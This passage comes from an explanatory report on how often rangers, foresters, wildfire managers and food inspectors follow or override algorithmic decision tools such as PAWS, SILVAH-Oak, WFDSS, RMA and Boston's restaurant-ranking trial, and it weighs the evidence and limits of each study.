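Some changes to the planner dealt with smaller overrides. The planner sometimes sent patrollers over a mountaintop, a short way down the other side and back up again. The researchers expected patrollers to find this annoying and skip the descent, so they let routes turn around at the summit. They also limited total working time, because patrollers stop to record what they see and a loop over new ground takes longer than walking back along the same ridge.

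Patrollers seem to have found the new routes easier to follow. Fang and colleagues published a map of one day in August 2015 when the team "mostly followed" the suggested route, but did not report how closely patrollers followed the routes on other days. Over about 130 kilometres of PAWS patrols, teams recorded 0.86 signs of human activity per kilometre, compared with 0.57 on earlier patrols for a tiger survey. The researchers warned that the comparison was unfair because the earlier patrols had a different purpose.

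Patrol planners also said the top-ranked routes were close to the ones they would have drawn themselves. This suggests that the routes were practical and could save planners time, but not that PAWS changed where patrols went. The 20 kilometres of PAWS patrols through areas new to the patrollers are better evidence that it did. Teams found 1.09 human signs per kilometre there, which is promising but amounts to only about 22 signs.

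### Why an exact route is the wrong advice

Even a walkable route can be too specific. In 2019, Tambe and Lily Xu, who led the 2019 study, rode with rangers in Srepok on their motorbikes. They learned that rangers rarely keep to a single path because they follow clues such as trampled grass, the environmental news site Mongabay reported in 2020. Xu and Tambe concluded that prescribing an exact route was unrealistic. They also realized that PAWS should suggest campsites with running water, because rangers camped on patrols lasting several days.

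It therefore makes more sense for PAWS to propose areas to search and places to camp, and let rangers decide how to move between them. This also affects how researchers should measure adherence. A ranger who leaves a suggested line to follow fresh tracks is using private information that did not exist when PAWS made the plan. Researchers who compare the ranger's GPS route with the line would count this as an override, even if the ranger agreed with the plan and was serving its purpose.

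A newer system in Malaysia makes following signs of poachers part of the plan. Pickles (2026), in *Catching needles in haystacks*, describes a decade of patrols in the Kenyir Core Area, 1,200 square kilometres of mountainous forest. Pickles, who works for the conservation group Panthera, had also helped develop the Malaysian version of PAWS. Rangers there first walk routes prioritised by how poachers use the terrain and the time since the last patrol. Once they find signs of an active group, they search a smaller area for its camp.

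The detection rate for active groups rose from 16% to 50% after the change, and the success rate for locating their camps rose from 20% to 56%. The number of patrol teams stayed the same, so extra staff do not explain the improvement. But this is a before-and-after comparison, and the rangers may also have become more experienced over the decade.

### What the field tests found

The first test of PAWS's risk predictions lasted a month and covered two areas of Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test* (2018), report that rangers received GPS points and used their own knowledge to decide where to search around them. The rangers found 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares, compared with a historical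 average of 2.28 signs a month. That average was low partly because rangers had rarely patrolled these areas. The test had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the predictions were accurate.

A larger test in the same park compared 5 areas where PAWS predicted a high risk of poaching with 22 where it predicted a low risk. Each area covered nine square kilometres, and the researchers did not tell rangers which were which. In 2017, Gholami and Ford reported 15 snare sightings in the high-risk areas and 4 in the low-risk areas over five months. Rangers had walked 130 kilometres in the high-risk areas and 322 in the low-risk areas, so they made about nine times as many sightings per kilometre in the high-risk areas.

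The result depends heavily on one area. Only two of the five high-risk areas had any snare sightings, and the published average and standard deviation imply that one of them had 12 of the 15 sightings. A poacher may set many snares close together, so this clustering is unsurprising, but it makes the ninefold difference very uncertain.

Xu and colleagues then ran tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok with three levels of risk, which they again hid from the rangers. They chose areas with little past patrolling, so that the model could not succeed just by repeating old patrol patterns. In Srepok, they gave 72 rangers the centre points of 15 blocks, five for each level of risk. The table shows how many one-kilometre squares the rangers patrolled and in how many they found poaching.

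| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |

In a second round at Srepok in February and March 2019, rangers found poaching in 7 of 22 high-risk squares (32%). The difference between risk levels was again statistically significant.

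The Srepok results are more convincing than those from Murchison Falls because rangers in Srepok searched the three groups about equally, covering between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometres per square in the first round. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about 5 kilometres per high-risk square and only 2.5 per low-risk square, which gave them more chances to find poaching where the predicted risk was high. For every 100 kilometres they walked in each group, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk squares, 10 medium-risk squares and 5 low-risk squares. By that measure, PAWS could identify the safest areas but not the most dangerous ones.

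Xu and colleagues suggest that the Murchison Falls rangers walked further in high-risk areas because they already sensed where poaching was likely. If so, the rangers' judgment matched the software's predictions before they had seen them. But the rangers may also have stayed longer in some areas because they were finding snares there.

The Srepok rangers removed more than 1,000 snares in the first month, compared with 200 or 300 in a normal month. It is unclear how much of the increase was due to PAWS. Rangers found poaching in 32 squares that month, but the test blocks account for only 19 squares over two months, so they probably removed some of the snares elsewhere in the park.

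### What the tests leave out

The researchers had good reason to hide the risk levels, because rangers who know that an area is high-risk may search it more carefully and find more snares for that reason alone. But rangers can't accept or reject a prediction they haven't seen. In the larger Queen Elizabeth test, the researchers sent them mostly to places where PAWS expected little poaching, which are not places it would normally recommend. Rangers who went there were cooperating with an experiment, so their visits are weak evidence of whether they would trust a risk map.

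The tests also compared high-risk areas with lower-risk ones, but not with the areas rangers would have picked themselves, so PAWS could rank areas correctly and still add nothing to an experienced ranger's judgement. When its developers visited a reserve in Belize, rangers already knew some of the high-risk areas on the map well, according to a blog post by SMART. Others were off the trails, where the advice had more chance of changing a patrol.

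Asking rangers to give up a familiar patrol would be a harder test of acceptance. In Murchison Falls, PAWS rated some heavily patrolled places as low risk, including parts of the northwest. The field tests excluded such places by design, so they do not show whether rangers would patrol them less often on the software's advice.

The closest thing to an adherence rate comes from the first Srepok round, in which rangers patrolled 118 of the 135 squares in the 15 blocks, or 87%. This suggests that rangers can carry out a plan made of areas, at least when their managers have agreed to a trial, but it is unclear how many of those squares they would have visited anyway.

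Rangers may also leave a plan unfinished without disagreeing with it. In Murchison Falls, they missed some of the selected blocks because the park was short of staff. In March 2019, managers sent some of the Srepok rangers to help a nearby park with a surge in illegal logging. Both cases would look like overrides in a log of proposed and completed patrols.

### Where things stand in 2026

The developers planned to make PAWS widely available through SMART. In 2019, Tambe expected to launch an improved version in 10 to 20 parks the following February. By late 2020, the risk maps were ready for the next version of SMART, but the feature that recommends patrols was not. SMART later offered a trial version of PAWS with SMART 7. When a park has only the risk map, it is harder to tell whether managers have overridden the advice, because they must plan patrols from the map themselves and can reasonably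 do so in many ways.

Some of the evidence on whether rangers accept the software comes from asking them, as in a survey in Sumatra on their willingness to use PAWS. Laure Joanny, a researcher at the University of Sheffield who studies conservation technology, told Mongabay that rangers might see the software as a sign that large organisations lack confidence in them. The field tests could not detect this reaction because the rangers did not see the predictions.

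More recent work has focused on improving predictions. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced WildFlow, a model that separately estimates whether poaching is happening and whether rangers would detect it. On past records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, it scored 7% and 10% higher than the best alternative on a standard measure of accuracy for rare events.

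Kong and colleagues planned pilots in Murchison Falls and in Cross River National Park in Nigeria. Rangers would again receive patrol plans without the risk levels. The researchers would keep patrol effort similar across the groups, which should avoid the main problem with the earlier Murchison Falls test. The team would wait until the pilots succeeded before adding WildFlow to SMART, holding workshops with rangers and comparing the model's recommendations with rangers' intuition. No results from either pilot appear to have been published as of December 2026.

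Other patrol-planning tools are at an even earlier stage. *Improving Community-Participated Patrol for Anti-Poaching* (2024) describes a tool for dividing patrols between rangers and villagers in a tiger reserve in northeast China. The researchers compared its plan on paper with the existing patrols and hoped to work with the local forest bureau on future changes.

There also appears to be no published figure for how often, in normal use, rangers carry out the patrols PAWS proposes. Parks that use SMART already have much of the data needed, because SMART stores the GPS positions rangers record on patrol. These parks could check how many of the proposed areas rangers reached and ask patrol leaders to note why they skipped the others. Patrol leaders would also need to note their own plans before opening the risk map.

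## How do foresters and wildfire managers use their decision tools?

Managers of Pennsylvania's state forests followed the recommendations of SILVAH-Oak, a tool for oak forests, in 69% of 97 cases (Rittenhouse, Leites and colleagues, 2018, *Insights on the use of decision-support tools to sustain forest ecosystems*). There appears to be no comparable figure for the tools that American wildfire managers use, but interviews suggest that these managers often consult a tool to check or justify a choice they have already made.

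### How SILVAH-Oak makes a recommendation

The original SILVAH, short for Silviculture of Allegheny Hardwoods, was developed because many harvested forests in northwestern Pennsylvania were not growing back. Foresters there had begun harvesting whole stands (patches of forest managed as a unit) at once in the 1950s and 1960s. Scientists found that deer were eating the seedlings, ferns and beech shoots were shading them out, and harvests worked best where plenty of young trees were already growing.

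To use SILVAH, a forester samples the stand's canopy, seedlings and undergrowth, then enters the results with site data and the aims for the stand. The tool summarises the stand's condition and recommends a treatment, such as thinning the stand or killing the ferns with herbicide before a harvest. In *SILVAH*, Brose, Knopp and Stout call the tool an "expert system", meaning that it applies rules written by specialists. It also simulates growth, so the forester can compare treatments.

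The rules depend on thresholds. David Marquis, who led the early research, recalls in the U.S. Forest Service's *SILVAH* (2019) that foresters already knew a harvest needed enough seedlings and few competing plants, but nobody had worked out how many seedlings were enough or how many competing plants were too many. His team drew a decision chart and prioritized research that would fill its gaps.

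A threshold can produce different advice for two nearly identical stands. Suppose the rules allow a harvest when 70% of the sample plots have enough seedlings, and a stand has 68%. A forester who knows that the plots missed a dense patch of seedlings could reasonably harvest anyway.

### Why managers followed it, and why some did not

When the Pennsylvania managers departed from SILVAH-Oak's recommendations, in about 30 of the 97 cases, they objected to the tool's thresholds or cited factors it left out. These objections concern how well the rules fitted a stand and show little sign of algorithm aversion. People may give more respectable reasons than their real ones, but later research also found gaps in the tool. *Decision Support Tools to Inform the Rehabilitation and Management of High Graded Forests*, published in 2022, concluded that SILVAH may need changes to give good advice on stands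 where past loggers took only the best trees.

How often managers followed the recommendation also varied widely with how they received it. The 69% is therefore an average of quite different rates, and it could change if the state delivered the same advice in another way. It is harder to say how much the delivery itself mattered. Unless the delivery method was assigned at random, managers who received the advice by the method with the higher rate may also have had easier stands or more faith in the tool.

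Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the high adherence to the tool's development, which centred on managers. *SILVAH-OAK* (Stout, Brose and colleagues, 2007) reports that the state's Bureau of Forestry worked with scientists throughout the research. The tool's history partly supports this explanation. *SILVAH 5.1* reports that foresters made little use of the original SILVAH in the region's mixed-oak forests, and almost none in neighbouring regions, because they did not think it applied there. The joint work on an oak version started in late 1999.

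But that work both involved managers in the design and gave the tool rules for oak. Managers may have followed SILVAH-Oak mainly because it finally suited their forests, or because the scientists ran training courses on it. Evidence from one agency using one tool isn't enough to separate these explanations. Separating them would require comparing SILVAH-Oak with a similar tool that scientists had built without the managers.

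Like any adherence rate, the 69% includes cases in which the tool made no difference, and an older test suggests there could be many. Around 1980, Hammermill Paper Company asked several of its most experienced foresters to prescribe a treatment for each stand in a large block of its land, then ran SILVAH on the same stands. Marquis recalls that most of the prescriptions were the same. Where they differed, the foresters agreed that they had missed something and adopted SILVAH's recommendation.

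Taken literally, that is a switch rate of 100%, but Marquis gives no counts and was recalling a test of his own tool almost four decades later. He also dates the computer program to about 1985, so either the date of the test is wrong or the company used an earlier version of the system. Hammermill was not neutral either, because Norm Tuttle, who worked there, had urged Congress to fund the research. The foresters agreed that SILVAH was right, but that does not show that the trees grew better.

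### The main wildfire tools

On a large fire in the United States, a line officer, the agency official responsible for the decision, works with the incident management team that runs the response. Their tools mostly provide maps and a structure for discussion, whereas SILVAH proposes a specific treatment.

The Wildland Fire Decision Support System, or WFDSS, is a website where federal managers analyse a fire and record their strategy. Federal policy requires them to use it once a fire outgrows the first response, or when they want the fire to benefit the land while they protect people and property. The resulting document covers what the fire threatens, the managers' objectives, the course of action they chose and why, and the likely cost.

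Before the fire season, local staff and their partners meet to draw up Potential Operational Delineations, or PODs, which are plans that mark the roads, rivers and ridges where crews would have a good chance of stopping a fire. When a fire starts, managers already have a map of possible control lines.

Risk Management Assistance, or RMA, began in 2016 and at first sent specialists to large fires. In 2020 the Forest Service moved it to a public online dashboard. One map scores how hard it would be to fight a fire in each place. Another uses machine learning to identify places where crews are likely to contain a fire, based on where they contained past ones. Other maps estimate the danger from standing dead trees and the time needed to reach a hospital.

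An override is harder to define for these tools than for SILVAH. A team that builds its line on a poorly rated ridge has departed from the map, but one that sees a well-rated ridge and attacks the fire elsewhere may have had an objective the map does not cover, such as protecting a town.

### What fire managers told researchers

The most complete account of how managers use these tools is *Wildfire decision support tools*, by Rapp, Courtney and colleagues (2026). They found 558 articles published up to the end of 2025 and kept only the ten based on interviews, focus groups or open survey questions about fire practitioners' actual use of a named tool. They then added three articles by following up citations and 14 reports from outside academic journals, for a total of 27 papers.

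All but two of the papers are about the United States. The 14 reports came only from organisations connected to researchers already in the review, so the same groups appear repeatedly. Tyler Aldworth, a co-author of the review, was the lead author of 6 of the 27 papers. Agreement among many papers about an obstacle is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the papers came from independent groups.

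Rapp and colleagues sort the barriers to using decision tools into five groups: poor communication, agency culture, the landscape, a lack of staff or other resources, and problems with the tools themselves. What helped was mostly the opposite, such as training, supportive leaders, easy-to-use software and knowing about a tool before a fire began. Managers also trusted fire models more when they knew the analyst who had run them, and were more sceptical of RMA staff whom they saw as outsiders.

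Some of these barriers keep teams from using the tools. On some fires, for example, local managers had PODs but did not consistently pass them to the incoming team.

### Pressure to put out every fire

American fire agencies have long tried to put fires out as quickly as possible, and many managers still feel pressure to do so. Crews can attack a fire directly at its edge, or they can fall back to a road or ridge and stop it there, which is called an indirect strategy. The RMA and POD maps are especially useful for planning an indirect strategy, so a manager who feels obliged to attack directly has little reason to consult them.

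Some line officers in areas prone to long and dangerous fires said they would probably suppress any fire at the smallest possible size. The RMA dashboard could help them compare strategies, but they had effectively chosen one before the fire started. Forest guards in Himachal Pradesh faced a similar problem with planting targets.

Managers find more use for the tools where leaders accept other strategies. For *The Diffusion of Risk Management Assistance for Wildland Fire Management*, Beeton, Aldworth and colleagues (2025) surveyed 94 people about the use of Risk Management Assistance (RMA) on 69 fires in 2021 and interviewed 14 people who had worked on two fires in 2022. One line officer said that regional and local leaders supported using such tools, and that the forest's staff turned to the dashboard for fires they could not reach quickly. Other users found the maps helped them explain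 why a direct attack would be unwise.

Most of the survey's respondents considered the RMA tools accurate, relevant and easy to use. But the researchers had no list of users, so they couldn't calculate a response rate, and they chose interviewees who had used RMA to inform decisions. People who had tried the tools and given up on them were probably underrepresented, as in the survey of ePSA users.

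### The belief that a good manager needs no tool

Some managers told interviewers that their own expertise made WFDSS or RMA unnecessary, or that a good fire manager should not need the information. These responses don't necessarily show algorithm aversion, because someone who objects to needing help might also reject a human adviser.

Experienced managers have information that their models lack. In Falconer's *AI's growing role in wildfire response* (2026), Jason Fallon of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service gave the example of residents at the end of a road who have no vehicles and will need help to evacuate. A model will not account for them unless someone has entered that information.

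Unfamiliar fires can make managers either more or less willing to use a tool. Some of the people Beeton and colleagues studied had turned to RMA because their experience was less useful when fires behaved in ways they had not seen before. Others doubted that the models could cope with extreme fires either, and one team member said that people under stress go back to what they know.

Forest Research, the British Forestry Commission's research agency, studied the use of forestry decision tools between 2009 and 2013 through 30 interviews, an online survey and a literature review. The Commission had adopted many of the tools, but not everyone used them. Some foresters distrusted the scientists or felt that the tools threatened their professional judgement. Training was also poor, and the researchers called for more clarity about where the tools fitted into decisions.

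Forest Research suggested that making the tools compulsory could increase their use, but only if they were easy to use and met a real need. For example, managers must use WFDSS on many fires, but they find it complicated, and many use it mainly to record decisions they have made without it.

### Models that do not match the ground

Two of RMA's most popular maps show where fires are hard to fight and where crews are likely to contain them. Both assume fixed fire conditions, so they do not change with the weather forecast. On a cool, damp day, crews may be able to work safely in a place still rated as difficult.

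One team member told Beeton and colleagues that crews had sometimes gone ahead and succeeded where the maps showed little chance of success, most often because of changes in the weather or season. But a line officer said that when the maps pointed to a large area, teams tended to discard them and rely on local knowledge, which led to "yet another indirect line that will either get burned over or never used".

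These two comments are among the few descriptions of overrides in the wildfire research, and they do not show which kind is more common. The second also counts an unused line as a failure, although it may have been a sensible precaution in case the wind changed.

Some users trusted RMA more after seeing that the final edge of a fire matched the maps. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because if crews build lines where the map shows good odds, more fires will stop there, even if another ridge would have worked just as well. Nobody finds out whether a line would have held where no crew built one, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

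### Analysis that arrives too late

A forester can usually take a few days to consider SILVAH's advice, but a fire may change while staff are still entering data. Managers interviewed for *Exploring adoption of the wildland fire decision support system* (Noble and Paveglio, 2020) liked many parts of the system, WFDSS, but saw it mainly as a way to document decisions. They also said crews' actions did not always match the decisions in the system. They blamed late results, the system's complexity and the way the agency had introduced it.

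A shortage of skilled users makes the delays worse. Fillmore and Paveglio (2023) interviewed 46 Forest Service employees in the Southwest for *Use of the Wildland Fire Decision Support System (WFDSS)*. They found that a small group did most of the work of running the program and that others contributed through that group.

Because of these delays, a difference between the WFDSS decision and what crews did is poor evidence that they overrode it. They may have acted before the decision was ready, or the wind may have changed and made it obsolete.

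The version of WFDSS released for the 2025 fire season can include PODs and the two RMA maps. This should help with the common complaint that analysts had to switch between websites, but it may do less about the lack of time and skilled staff. Beeton and colleagues did not yet know how managers had used the new features when they wrote in December 2025.

### Using a tool to confirm a choice

*Wildfire decision support tools: an exploratory study of use in the United States* (Rapp, Rabung and colleagues, 2020) found that managers used models of weather and fire behaviour, but the models did not dictate their decisions. Several papers in the 2026 review describe managers who already had a plan and used a tool to confirm it. In one study, users of RMA said it had not changed their actions but had supported their plans or helped them decide whether to send someone to check the ground. People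 planning forest treatments said another tool, RADS, had highlighted the areas they already considered important.

This can be useful even if the tool rarely changes the plan. Suppose a manager picks the right ridge for a control line 70% of the time. A map agrees with 80% of the manager's good choices and 40% of the bad ones:

| | Map agrees | Map disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good choices | 56 | 14 | 70 |
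| Bad choices | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

When the map matches the manager's judgment, the chance that the manager is right rises from 70% to about 82%. When it doesn't, the chance falls to about 44%. A manager who sends a scout to the ridge in those 32 cases could catch 18 of the 30 mistakes before crews start work. In the other 68 cases, the manager can proceed with a little more confidence.

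But this check works only if the manager seriously reconsiders the plan when the map conflicts with it. A manager who always dismisses a conflicting map will make the same 30 mistakes and feel more confident about 12 of them. The check is also worthless if the manager looks through several maps and shows colleagues only the one that supports the plan. Rapp and colleagues warn that confirming a choice in this way may reflect confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

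Using a map to make a decision and using it to explain one both look like agreement with the tool from the outside, but timing can help to distinguish them. A manager who checks the map before sending out crews can still change the plan, while one who checks it afterwards can only use it to explain the choice. A record written at that later stage may not show what led to the decision.

Tools that confirm a leader's plan can also help the rest of the group. WFDSS and RMA gave line officers, fire teams and outside partners the same information to discuss, and some users valued this more than the analysis itself. Even when the leader's plan stayed the same, the evidence may have been new to others and could have helped them question the plan.

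### Do the tools improve decisions?

None of the 27 papers in the 2026 review directly measured whether a tool improved decisions. Their evidence was what users said, sometimes supplemented by researchers' observations of them at work. Researchers can learn from this why someone ignored a map, but not easily whether ignoring it was a mistake. Rapp and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that people can feel more confident in their decisions without making better ones.

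The researchers argue for judging a decision by how well it fits the manager's stated priorities. In their example, a manager planning to clear flammable vegetation cares most about cost, then the area treated, then smoke. Choosing an expensive plan because it produces less smoke would be inconsistent with those priorities. One reason to judge decisions this way is that outcomes depend partly on luck, so a well-chosen control line can still fail because of a freak wind.

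However, consistency alone doesn't show whether managers should follow a tool. A manager with clear priorities and an inaccurate map could make a perfectly consistent decision to build a line in the wrong place. Researchers also need to check the map's predictions against what happens on many fires, so that luck averages out.

Rapp and colleagues suggest testing the tools in an existing course for senior fire managers, where five to eight teams often work through identical simulated fires at the same time. Researchers could give a tool to only some of the teams and compare their decisions. They could also ask each team to write down its plan before seeing the tool's maps, to measure the switch rate, which interviews can't provide. The simulations would leave out much of the political pressure of a real fire, so a tool that changed decisions on the course might still change few in the field.

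Newer tools may give managers more specific advice. Léonard Boussioux of the University of Washington and colleagues are working on a system that predicts how several fires will develop under different levels of suppression, then recommends how to divide crews among them. Fire managers could compare its recommendation with their own plan and record why they departed from it. Fallon told Falconer that such research could help with decisions, but "I don't think we know yet to what degree".

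## Do inspectors visit the places an algorithm picks?

In a 2016 trial, restaurant inspectors in Boston visited 61% of the restaurants at the top of their own rankings, but less than a third of those at the top of two algorithms' rankings. The inspectors had recorded their rankings before they saw any advice, a step that most research on rangers, foresters and fire managers doesn't include. Few field trials compare inspectors' choices with an algorithm's in this way, although one in Senegal did so with tax inspectors.

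### How the Boston trial worked

Boston's inspectors each covered at least one of the city's 22 wards. The city aimed to inspect every restaurant twice a year, but the inspectors didn't have time, so they chose which restaurants to visit and were told to put the riskiest first. Each violation counted as 1 if it was minor, such as standing water, 2 if it was critical, such as fruit flies, and 5 if it could directly cause illness, such as poor refrigeration. A restaurant's weighted violations are the sum of these numbers.

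*How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) describes the trial, which ran for four periods of about two weeks each. At the start of each period, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank the restaurants in their wards in the order they should visit them. The city also ranked the restaurants with two algorithms. One ranked them by the average number of violations found in their past inspections. The other was a random forest, a machine-learning model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it used past inspections and data from the review website Yelp. This model had come second in a contest run by the city.

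Each inspector then received a randomly ordered list of the top restaurants from all three rankings, usually about 15 from each. The city called this a "new way of doing inspections" and asked inspectors to work down the list. An inspector who followed the list would have visited about the same share of each ranking's picks, so a large gap between the shares would show that inspectors were choosing restaurants themselves.

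The inspectors' own rankings show only roughly where they would have gone without advice, because they normally decided during the day where to go instead of planning two weeks ahead. Some also ranked only a few restaurants, and all the inspectors knew that the city would add others.

### What the inspectors did with the lists

When inspectors visited restaurants from their own top 20, they found an average of 8.19 weighted violations. They found 4.02 more at restaurants picked by the simple average and 4.51 more at those picked by the random forest, which is nearly one extra serious violation per visit. The trial was too small to show whether the random forest was better than the simple average, but the city could have achieved much of the improvement with the simple average, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet.

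But inspectors visited only 32% of the simple average's picks and 31% of the random forest's, compared with 61% of their own. If each ranking supplied 100 different restaurants, inspectors would make 124 visits at these rates and find an average of about 10.4 weighted violations per visit. If they visited only the random forest's picks, the average would be 12.7. This is just an illustration, because many restaurants were actually on more than one list.

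Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a draft from 2022, dealt with the overlap by separating the restaurants that were in only one ranking's top 20 from those that were in several:

| In the top 20 of | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
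| Random forest only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one ranking | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

These figures imply an average of about 9.2 weighted violations across the 280 visits. That is lower than the 10.4 in the illustration because most visits were to restaurants that only the inspectors had picked. The restaurants on more than one ranking had the most violations, but inspectors visited only 30% of them. Many of these were restaurants that both algorithms had picked but the inspectors had not.

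Inspectors skipped some restaurants because the lists were too long to finish, so not every skip was an override. If they had treated every restaurant on the list alike, they would have visited about 42% of each group. Instead, they visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had picked and 28% of those that only one of the algorithms had picked, and this gap shows the override. Nearly every inspector favoured their own choices, so a few stubborn individuals do not explain the result.

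### Why they skipped the algorithms' picks

After the trial, the inspectors' most common explanation was that the algorithms ignored distance. They said they had tried to visit the closest restaurants while giving priority to those they thought most likely to have violations. To check this, Glaeser and colleagues compared the distance to each inspector's next stop with the distance to the nearest unvisited restaurant that the algorithms had picked. The algorithms' pick was often closer. This is evidence against the explanation but does not rule it out, because an inspector may plan a whole day's visits in one area, and the nearest pick may be in the wrong direction.

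The researchers also tested whether inspectors were serving other goals of the department. The restaurants that only the inspectors picked had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 for the simple average's picks and 153 for the random forest's. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. The inspectors' picks also didn't have more of the most serious violations or significantly more Yelp reviews, which are a rough sign of how many people eat at a restaurant.

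Fairness is another possible motive. In the 2019 draft, about 54% of the restaurants the algorithms picked served what the researchers called ethnic cuisine, compared with 32% of those the inspectors picked. Some departments are wary of targeting these restaurants, and an inspector could reasonably share that concern. Neither draft tests whether this concern affected the visits.

Inspectors might also have avoided restaurants whose owners they knew. The researchers think this is unlikely because the city moved inspectors to a new ward every two years, and inspectors visited many restaurants less than twice a year. Inspectors also tended to pick older businesses, whose owners they would have had the most time to get to know.

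Inspectors may instead have preferred older businesses because they relied on rules of thumb. People involved in the trial said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, and older or cheaper places. In the 2022 draft, the restaurants that only the inspectors had picked were 7.3 years old on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple average's picks and 1.7 for the random forest's. The 2019 draft gives much higher ages and finds no significant difference, so the evidence is weak. If inspectors used such rules, they would have seen little reason to visit a new restaurant that was not a chain, even if it had a bad record.

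Algorithm aversion is an unlikely explanation, because the city did not present the extra restaurants as an algorithm's choices. It told inspectors that its data team had used data to find places more likely to have violations, and inspectors reportedly liked the idea. But they could easily recognise which restaurants they had ranked themselves, and they may have trusted their own judgement more than anyone else's.

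The trial cannot establish which of these explanations is right. The researchers' 2022 draft found little evidence that inspectors were serving other goals. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023), concluded that inspectors overrode the advice partly to serve such goals, which may have been sensible, but did not improve outcomes by doing so.

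### Were the skipped restaurants cleaner?

The researchers knew the number of violations only for restaurants that inspectors visited. They call this problem attrition, which is another case of selective labels. If inspectors recognised the dirtiest kitchens among the algorithms' picks and visited only those, the algorithms would look better than they were.

The researchers checked whether inspectors had mainly visited the algorithms' highest-ranked picks. They found only small differences in rank, and restaurants near the top of a list did not have noticeably more violations than those lower down. However, this check cannot detect whether inspectors acted on private information, because an inspector who knew that a restaurant had just replaced its kitchen could skip it whether it was ranked second or eighteenth.

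The table shows that inspectors skipped 79 of the 108 restaurants that only the random forest had picked. For the 108 to be no worse than the restaurants that only the inspectors had picked, the skipped ones would need to average about 5 weighted violations, less than half the 11.8 found at the 29 they visited. Inspectors would have needed to be very good at spotting dirty restaurants on the algorithm's list, even though they had left those same restaurants off their own list. This is possible if seeing a name reminded them of a problem, but it seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

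Violation counts can also depend on how strict the inspector is. A restaurant may have a bad record because a strict inspector used to cover its ward, and both algorithms would then send more inspectors there. Random visits to skipped restaurants would have solved the attrition problem but not this one. The city would also have needed to send two inspectors to some restaurants to see how much their counts differed.

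### What other departments do

Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments to see whether Boston was unusual. Some had run pilots that used data to prioritise inspections, but all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

The 2022 draft gives more detail on the first 29 departments, which covered 37 large American cities. Seven used a data-driven method. Those that had tried sophisticated models had all dropped them for simpler ones. Most of the departments without a data-driven method believed they needed more data or technical skill, although they all had records of past inspections, which were enough for the simple average in Boston.

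More than 70% of the 29 rated inspectors' discretion as very important. Managers said inspectors knew which businesses tended to have problems and could plan a sensible route. One said, for example, that restaurants near a baseball stadium may need more inspections around the start of the season because they get busier. Two departments valued discretion partly because it made the job more satisfying and reduced burnout.

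Some inspectors never used the algorithm's recommendations, so they had nothing to override. In one department, 39% of 36 inspectors had never used them, and only four used them weekly. Most of the others looked at them monthly, quarterly or when they moved to a new district. Few inspectors called the tool useless, and the largest group felt neutral about it. An inspector who checks the list once a quarter may get a useful introduction to a new district, but the list will have little effect on where that inspector goes day to day.

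Boston experimented with targeting for a few more years, then went back to scheduling inspections by complaints and the number of visits each restaurant was due.

Other cities have given inspectors less choice. Chicago's health department introduced a risk model in 2015. According to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019), the director of food protection wrote the inspectors' schedules after considering the model's scores, expert knowledge and practical limits. *Machine-learned epidemiology* (2018) describes trials in Las Vegas and Chicago in which health departments sent inspectors to restaurants an algorithm had chosen, without telling them which visits it had prompted. The algorithm prompted only 61 of 5,038 inspections in Las Vegas and 71 of 5,880 in Chicago. Inspectors can't avoid the algorithm's picks when someone else writes their schedules, but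 whoever writes the schedules still can.

### How planners in Hangzhou used risk scores

*Leveraging AI for fine-grained food safety risk forecasting in sparse data conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run with the provincial regulator in Hangzhou, a large city in eastern China, in October 2024. Office-based officials made two plans, each for 100 batches of food samples. They relied on their own judgement for the first plan. For the second, they saw a model's risk score for each type of place that sells or serves food. The same inspection team collected the samples for both plans.

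| Type of place | Risk score | Batches without scores (failures) | Batches with scores (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers' markets | 0.99 | 37 (7) | 15 (3) |
| Small grocery stores | 0.92 | 4 (0) | 15 (1) |
| Others | 0.89 | 2 (0) | 15 (3) |
| Small restaurants | 0.86 | 8 (1) | 13 (1) |
| Medium restaurants | 0.73 | 8 (1) | 14 (2) |
| Large restaurants | 0.61 | 4 (0) | 14 (1) |
| Wholesale markets | 0.18 | 14 (0) | 14 (0) |
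| Fresh food stores | 0.04 | 23 (0) | 0 |
| Supermarkets (three sizes) | 0.01–0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 (9) | 100 (11) |

The officials seem to have treated a score of 0.1 as a cut-off. They assigned no batches to places that scored below it and spread the batches almost evenly among the rest. Wholesale markets, with a score of 0.18, got 14 batches, while farmers' markets, at 0.99, got 15. Wang and colleagues suggest that the officials were simplifying a complicated set of numbers. The officials may also have wanted a reasonable sample from every type of place that seemed risky, or doubted that the scores were precise enough to justify larger differences.

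The plan with scores found 11 failures in 100 batches and the plan without them found 9 in 100, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because of the scores, officials stopped sampling fresh food stores, where the other plan had tested 23 batches and found no failures. But spreading the samples evenly also cut sampling at farmers' markets from 37 batches to 15. Officials had already identified these markets as a priority without the model, and about a fifth of the samples from them failed under both plans.

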